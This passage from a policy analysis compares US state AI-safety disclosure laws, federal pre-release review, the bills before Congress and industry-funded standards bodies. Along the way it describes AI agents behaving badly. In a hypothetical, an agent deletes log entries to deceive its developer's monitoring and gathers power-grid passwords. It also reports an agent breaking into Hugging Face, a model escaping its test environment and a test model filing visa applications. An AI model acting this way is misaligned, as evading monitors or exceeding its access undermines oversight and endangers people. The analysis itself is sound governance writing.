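| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Timing of internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or as the company specifies | Quarterly, or as the office agrees | Quarterly, or as the agency agrees |
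| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developers pay the costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State's first incident summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

### New York's office

California chose its Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with wildfires and earthquakes, to receive incident reports. Illinois chose a similar agency. New York is creating an office to receive them inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department is used to handling confidential company information, and it already requires the firms it supervises to report many cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours.

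Large frontier developers will pay for the New York office. The department will divide its operating costs among them pro rata, although the act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue or something else. Illinois will charge developers in a similar way. California's SB 53 has no such levy, so the Office of Emergency Services has to compete for money with the state's other needs. Industry funding raises concerns about capture, but a company cannot withhold its share to protest a decision, and the department sets the amount.

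The office can also write rules, for example to require more information after an incident or to make companies send it their frameworks directly. The Illinois act contains no general rulemaking power, and the California agency can make rules only to recognise federal reporting standards as equivalent to its own. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them.

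From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. The statement mostly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. Filing is a condition of operating, as with a licence, but the act does not provide for the office to refuse a statement because a model is unsafe. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid share.

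New York is creating a supervisory office, but with few of a bank supervisor's tools. The act gives the office no power to inspect a company, test a model or stop a release, and the attorney general has to go to court for the larger penalties. How much the office supervises will probably depend on the rules it writes and the people it hires.

Officials may also hear from employees. California and Illinois prohibit a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The term covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming might therefore have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower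 Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments, including one that removed contractors, narrowed who is eligible. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general law has covered many independent contractors since 2022, so a contractor there may be better protected than one in California.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, when all three laws are in force, engineers at a large developer notice gaps in the logs of an AI agent that writes code for the company. By nine o'clock on Wednesday morning, nobody has been hurt, but the engineers have good reason to believe that the agent deleted the missing entries to deceive the developer's monitoring system, and that it was collecting passwords for a power company's controls.

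This probably counts as a critical safety incident. The definition covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the company knows enough to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so its reports are due by nine o'clock on Saturday morning. Illinois requires two reports, one to the agency and one to the attorney general.

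California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. If the company discovered it on Wednesday, it has until 18 March. But SB 53 does not define discovery. Lawyers for the company could argue that it had only a suspicion until its internal investigation ended, say on 12 March, which would move the deadline to 27 March. By then New York's office could have had a report for three weeks. (The EU's voluntary code sets deadlines of between two and 15 days.)

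If the engineers find that the agent is about to cut the power to a hospital, all three laws give the company 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police. The ordinary report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. The agency reviews this report and can pass it to other parts of government. None of the three laws lets the agency order the company to switch the agent off.

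### What SB 53 has produced so far

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to have a track record. Its effect on the publication of safety frameworks is hard to measure because, according to the legislature's findings, the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. SB 53 made the frameworks legally binding and required one from any large developer that had not written one. The number of incident reports is not public. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is due in January 2027.

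When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in was far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception might have applied, but the agent was in a test at the time, and the clause also requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois copied this definition, so their shorter reporting deadlines would have made no difference.

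OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had served the company with an investigative subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued on 16 November. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its models, some involving access to personal information. No court has yet examined these allegations.

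The claims that Mills describes are for public nuisance and for breaches of California's Unfair Competition Law, both of which are much older than SB 53. SB 53 expressly leaves such remedies available, and they may be more useful because a court can order a company to change its conduct under either, whereas SB 53 provides only for financial penalties against a developer that breaks its disclosure rules. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change, but no known report under SB 53 has led to as large a change.

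Newsom has moved towards the kind of law he vetoed. In September he ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations appeared two days after the lawsuit, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They propose that the state set minimum standards, that independent testers check models during training as well as after release, and that companies report more kinds of incident. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Powers this broad would presumably need new legislation.

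### The case for disclosure, and its limits

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the dilemma of legislating too early or too late. SB 53 lets companies use their own expertise to manage the risks, and requires them to produce evidence that later laws can draw on. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with mandated transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A statute that required particular tests in 2025 might well have failed to cover the agents of 2026. A company can revise its framework whenever it needs to, and must review it at least once a year.

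Disclosure also costs little. California did not need a new agency or laboratory, and the duties fall on a handful of companies that were already doing much of this work. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which may be because the laws cost them little. Companies sometimes welcome regulation because it burdens their smaller competitors, but the $500 million threshold makes that explanation less convincing here.

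The same flexibility allows a company to set itself an easy standard. Because SB 53 penalizes broken promises, a cautious lawyer will advise making fewer or vaguer promises. A company can also change a threshold it finds inconvenient. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so it could relax a safeguard, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later. Journalists and competitors would at least notice. Before SB 53, a company could have dropped a commitment without explanation.

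Illinois tries to address part of this through audits. From 2028, an outside firm must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the act's requirements on frameworks and publication. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can report that a developer did not follow its own framework, but has no mandate to decide that the framework was too weak. It is also unclear who will do the audits. Illinois's requirement starts two years earlier than the one in an earlier version of California's SB 53, which would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the new profession time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

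The penalties are very small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million is about 80 seconds of Alphabet's sales, while the EU's maximum for the company is about $12 billion. Fines for repeated violations could add up. Eighty unreported incidents could bring fines of up to $80 million in California, and up to $238 million in New York or Illinois if the first were fined $1 million and the other 79 were fined $3 million each. But these fines would apply only if the incidents were reportable, and California decided that the best-known incident was not.

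The reports will also be of little use unless someone at the agency can understand them. The conclusions in a summary of an internal risk assessment may depend on whether a test gave the model enough time or the right tools, and an emergency planner would not necessarily know how to judge that. California seems to be hiring specialists, since one contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at the Office of Emergency Services, though another has gone to Anthropic. Singer and colleagues want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

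I would not conclude from the Hugging Face case that disclosure has failed.

The incident fell outside a narrow definition, which legislators could widen while keeping the same approach. For instance, a duty to report any unauthorised access by a model to another organisation's computers would have covered the break-in whether or not anyone was hurt. It would also produce many more reports, including trivial ones, and the agencies would need enough skilled staff to identify the serious ones.

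### The dispute over federal pre-emption

A valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might violate the constitutional right to free speech by forcing developers to disclose information, an objection that bears directly on laws like SB 53. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Pozza and colleagues report that the administration wants Congress to replace the differing state laws with federal legislation.

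Supporters of pre-emption object to the cost of complying with many different laws, and Levi and colleagues already describe an "emerging patchwork". Supporters can also argue that a few states should not make policy for the whole country. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for the other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have become a de facto national standard. Voters in the other 47 states had no say in these laws. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a state emergency office generally lacks.

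The states mainly reply that no comparable federal law exists to replace theirs. Newsom accuses Washington of leaving regulation to the companies, and Singer and colleagues think California's experience can provide evidence for a later federal policy. Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois act, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, where government responded to real risks by building safeguards. The comparison is reasonable, but it also supports those who want federal rather than state rules, because the federal government sets most of the safety rules for American aircraft and cars.

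The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is fairly weak for these three, since a company that meets the shortest deadline and pays for the Illinois audit will have met most of the other requirements. The complaint would be stronger if California adopted its November proposals and other states adopted different rules.

All three laws also allow companies to meet some or all of the state's requirements by following a federal standard. California and New York can recognise a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as their own. A company that follows it then meets the state's reporting duty, though New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Congress could override the state laws without meeting any of these conditions. Much of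 the dispute is therefore about whether a federal law would replace the states' requirements or remove them without a replacement.

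## US federal review of models before release

The federal government has no law on frontier developers comparable to the three state laws, but it examines some models before companies release them, which none of those laws provides for. In 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' agreement. In 2026 the White House set up a more formal framework for pre-release review under an executive order, but did not publish the framework. Several bills in Congress would establish a similar framework in law.

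Donald Trump began his second term by removing federal constraints on AI. Fifteen months later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The main reason was a new class of models that find security flaws in software very quickly, including Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public over safety concerns. These models help defenders repair software and attackers break into it, so it matters who gets them first.

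Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". His former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Mitchell describes the May version as broader than the one he signed on 2 June, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two nearly identical.

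### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security share responsibility for the process. The Commerce Department, whose AI Safety Institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has only a consulting role.

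The EU and the three states use training compute to decide which models get extra attention. The NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do, which is closer to what a regulator cares about. But a company cannot tell in advance whether its model will qualify, because the benchmarks are secret and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was harmless to computer networks but very good at designing biological viruses would not meet the definition.

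Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the industry. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered and, if it is, give officials access for up to 30 days. This access comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", in the order's words, so the public might get the model some time later. News reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release. The government and the company choose the trusted partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. A bank or an electricity company could then use the model to find holes in its own systems before attackers had it.

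The order attaches no penalty or delay to a bad result, and its section on frontier models may not be read as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A company that disagrees with the NSA has no appeal under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court. The order provides no new money, so the agencies must work within their existing budgets.

### Restrictions on named models

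In June the government showed that it could also stop a release through export controls, which it placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the controls effectively took both models off the market, and that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available.

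Export controls can have this effect because they cover much more than shipments abroad. A company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. A developer with foreign engineers and customers worldwide could hardly operate normally while it applied for a licence.

The order's ban on licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only what officials may do under the order's section on frontier models. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, points out that the order does not address export controls, and that a covered frontier model is a strong candidate for them. A company that asks the NSA to classify its model may therefore help establish the grounds for restricting it.

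With OpenAI, the government relied on a request to limit a rollout. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with the company before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The companies had good reason to cooperate after what had happened to Anthropic. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

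### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed it to a group of companies the next day. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

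People briefed on the meetings described the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models, whose weights the company does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. These precautions are sensible because anyone who stole the weights would have the model without its developer's safeguards. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

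The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. This is a serious gap because checks before release are most useful for open models. A company can withdraw a closed model or add a filter to it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The framework also has no power over Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, which make some of the most capable open models.

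A month later, companies were still unsure how the process worked. A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that they were relying on memory because the White House had not let them copy or photograph the document. They did not know exactly who would review their models, and one source summarised the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework also lacked a process for publicly reporting incidents before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A White House official said only that implementation work was continuing.

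### Clayton's task force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

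Days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity, risks in biology and the control of models. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which companies will warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

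The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They did not specify a penalty, but the companies understood from the events of June what it could be.

In early December the six companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December, each is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set no deadline for the auditors to finish.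 A company could therefore meet the December requirement to have an auditor by signing a contract with one.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if the government and others work with the industry. The accord will be a fair test of that claim, though the public will struggle to follow it unless the companies or the task force publish the auditors' findings.

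### Approval before release, step by step

Any system for reviewing models before release needs a trigger, a submission, a test, a decision and an appeal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. The bill is a useful example because its sponsors have worked out most of these steps.

The bill applies above 10^26 operations of training compute, the same threshold as in the state laws. It sorts developers by size. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, measured over three years. Such a company would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private firm licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

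As part of submission, the company must give the verifier unredacted records at any time. This is much earlier than under the White House framework, in which officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, Fortune (2026) reports. A nearly finished model better reflects what customers will get, but by then the company has announced dates and signed contracts, and a serious fault is expensive to fix.

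The verifier decides whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test is hard to apply because the result depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster costing $1 billion, the expected loss is $100,000, and almost any commercial product would pass. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to start a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion.

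A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing it requires a new finding. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

The company could appeal at a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision appears to respond to the events of June, although an administration could still claim that export controls served another purpose.

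Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can release its model unless the government steps in, whereas under an approval system it must wait until the government agrees. The difference matters most when the agency is short of staff. An overworked agency lets dangerous models through if it can only veto releases, and delays safe ones if it must approve them.

Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its design, and in June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed similar certification for AI. The airliner's manufacturer applies for a type certificate, agrees with the FAA which rules the design must meet, and shows through analysis, ground tests and flights that it meets them. Later, major changes to the design need further approval, and the FAA can order airlines to fix a fault in every aircraft of the type. An AI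 agency with equivalent powers could block a release and require changes afterwards.

The analogy with aircraft certification is limited because certifying a new type of airliner usually takes five to nine years and engineers broadly agree on how a wing fails, and neither is true of AI. The FAA has also made serious mistakes. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees, and it did not fully understand flight-control software that Boeing had made more powerful late in development. Two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator could make similar mistakes, since it would rely on developers' knowledge at least as heavily as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

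### The bills in Congress

Two stronger bills appeared in early December, when Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was also before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's July version would have overridden them. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this, among other things, in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*.

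| | Who tests | Can the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | NSA and other federal agencies, if the company agrees | Not under the order; export controls have had that effect |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, by stepping in |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Yes, every release of an advanced model needs approval |
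| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

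### Arguments for and against

The case for reviewing models before release is that officials can act before harm occurs. The state laws work mainly through incident reports, which arrive after something has gone wrong, and fines cannot undo harm such as a successful attack on a power grid. Review also gives officials leverage when a company most wants something from them. In June, Anthropic strengthened its security within weeks, while the European Commission was still waiting for its powers to begin. That speed is impressive, although outsiders cannot judge how much safer the two models became.

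A check at release can come too late as well as too early. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, and a review of nearly finished models would start after that stage. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited a model that had just escaped its developer's test environment as the kind of incident that should not stay secret, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A company may also use a model in dangerous ways without ever releasing it, for instance to build the model's successor. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they do this, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

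Models also change after release. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and users find abilities that the testers missed. Supporters of review can reply that this doesn't justify skipping the first check, and that the bills address part of the problem. The SAFE AI Act would test models before internal use, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would assess the largest companies continuously. These additions would make review more like supervision than a single check, and would require far more staff than a 30-day test.

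The weakness of the tests is harder to answer. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance that evaluators will see this at least once in n independent runs is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If an agent breaks out once in every 10,000 runs, evaluators who run it 1,000 times have about a 10% chance of seeing it happen, and they would need about 30,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Once customers were giving the agent a million tasks a day, it would break out about 100 times a day. A pass can therefore reassure people more than it should. Cyber capability is probably the easiest place to start, since a model either breaks into a test system or it doesn't, and the NSA knows more about real attacks than most outside evaluators. Keeping the benchmarks secret stops companies from training their models to pass, but it also means independent researchers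 can't check the benchmarks for mistakes.

Critics also have legal concerns, because export controls turned a voluntary scheme into something close to a compulsory one without the safeguards that normally come with compulsion. The main statute on civilian export controls, passed in 2018, exempts decisions under it from most of the usual requirements for public notice, comment and court review. An administration could use the same power against a company whose politics it disliked. Trahan called the existing federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). These concerns are an argument for legislation, since a statute can require written reasons, time limits and a hearing. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

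Delay also hurts developers, though large companies can bear it more easily. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July and had released its successor, Astra, by 9 September, so a 30-day review would take up about half the time between the two models. OpenAI can sell its existing products while it waits, but a start-up with one model and a few months of cash may not survive. Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune's reporters they feared that customers would prefer closed models approved by the government. They had particular reason to complain about the framework because companies outside the August meeting did not know what it contained.

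The FRONTIER Act deals with this by requiring only the largest developers to hire a verifier, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train an extremely capable model and avoid the verifier. The secretary's emergency powers would still apply to it, but only if someone had told the secretary about the danger. It might be better to base the duty on capability, as the June order does, and have the government pay for small companies' tests.

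### After the November elections

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, so the new majority could try to obtain the August framework even without passing a law. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has her own regulatory framework, and her committee would be the natural place for a Senate bill that gave the Commerce Department these powers.

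Passing a bill will be difficult. Unfinished bills expire with the old Congress on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto a bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Republican support therefore matters, and it has fallen since the summer. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the July bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

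The administration has other options that need no votes, and may prefer an industry-funded standards body of the kind that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have proposed. It can also change the present system quickly, because the NSA's director can move the threshold for a covered model without consulting Congress or the public. No European or state official has that power over their own threshold. The next president could abolish the system just as easily.

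## An industry-funded standards body supervised by government

The bills in Congress would create a new federal regulator. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration considered having a private body do much of the same work. The body would write safety standards and test models, frontier developers would pay for it, and a government agency would supervise it. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organisation. Most of the AI proposals are based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

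### How FINRA works

A firm that trades securities for customers in the United States must generally belong to FINRA, and its brokers must register there. Congress made joining a self-regulatory organisation compulsory only in 1983, according to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, whose fees fund a $1.3 billion budget, almost as large as the SEC's (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). The fees average about $400,000 a firm, though large firms pay far more than small ones.

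A minor change to FINRA's rules takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs the SEC's approval after a period of public comment, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

Suppose FINRA's examiners inspect a brokerage and find a broker trading in customers' accounts mainly to earn commissions. FINRA can fine the firm, order it to compensate the customers, and suspend the broker or permanently bar them from the industry. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also bring its own case if FINRA does nothing.

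Industry members hold a minority of the seats on FINRA's board. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, counts 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

### Three proposals for AI

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. A frontier model would at first be one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as in the state laws, until officials or the FARO worked out a threshold based on capabilities. Before a major release, the company would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework, and outside auditors would check this once a year. The company could fix problems before the auditors completed their report, and the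 report would go to the FARO in confidence, so the public might never learn what the auditors had first found.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further on 14 July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers share frontier models with a standards body for up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. It would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. At first it would design the tests in consultation with the developers, but eventually write its own and keep them secret. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

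Hassabis's scheme would start as voluntary. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests had met that standard. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who helped lead the drafting of the EU's safety code, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the scheme compulsory. Without such a plan, developers could prolong the voluntary stage by disputing whether the tests worked.

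Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to the version in Claims Journal, the new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would help set the standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the regulator would test models, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

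| | Supervisor | Check on models | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | Commerce, Treasury or Energy department | Audits of procedures, later of the models too | Yes, for developers of frontier models |
| Hassabis's standards body | Federal government, agency not named | Up to 30 days of tests before release | Not at first |
| Bessent's plan | SEC | Undecided | Undecided |
| The companies' own body (September) | None | Standards for outside testing; may also run tests | Undecided |

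### From a federal plan to a private one

The idea had unusually broad support at first. Kahn lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who had generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it internally, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

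The main reason seems to have been opposition from other technology companies. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of a later report by The Information, names Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as the opponents. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for pre-release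 testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. The companies had not settled whether it would run tests itself, or how it would share that work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. They did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to take part in the first round of evaluations.

Although the companies modelled the Authority on FINRA, it would lack the features that give FINRA its power. No law would require developers to join, no agency could rewrite weak rules, and a company that broke the rules could presumably leave. The Authority would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft in 2023.

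The Authority may also open too late for one of its main jobs, certifying auditors. Under the accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September, each must have an external auditor by 31 December. If the Authority opens in 2027, the companies will already have chosen their first auditors.

### The argument from speed

Supporters of a self-regulatory organisation argue that it could hire better people and change its tests faster than a government agency. Thomas estimates that a very good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, while the main federal pay scale stops at about $200,000. Employing 200 such engineers would cost a private body $200 million a year. Split equally among five developers, that is $40 million each, or about 0.01% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. Computing power for the tests would add to the cost, but frontier developers could clearly afford it.

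Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but argues that in practice it never has. This is a little too strong, because Congress has already freed a regulator from annual budgets and ordinary salaries. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale, though it pays nothing like $1 million. Matching the pay at OpenAI would be much harder to defend to voters.

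The claim about rules is weaker than the one about pay. A government laboratory can replace an outdated test in a week, just as a private body can, because choosing a test does not usually require a formal rule. The NSA can already move its threshold without one. The law is more demanding when failing the test would keep a product off the market, because changing the test then changes what a company may sell. Courts are likely to expect a public official to approve such a change.

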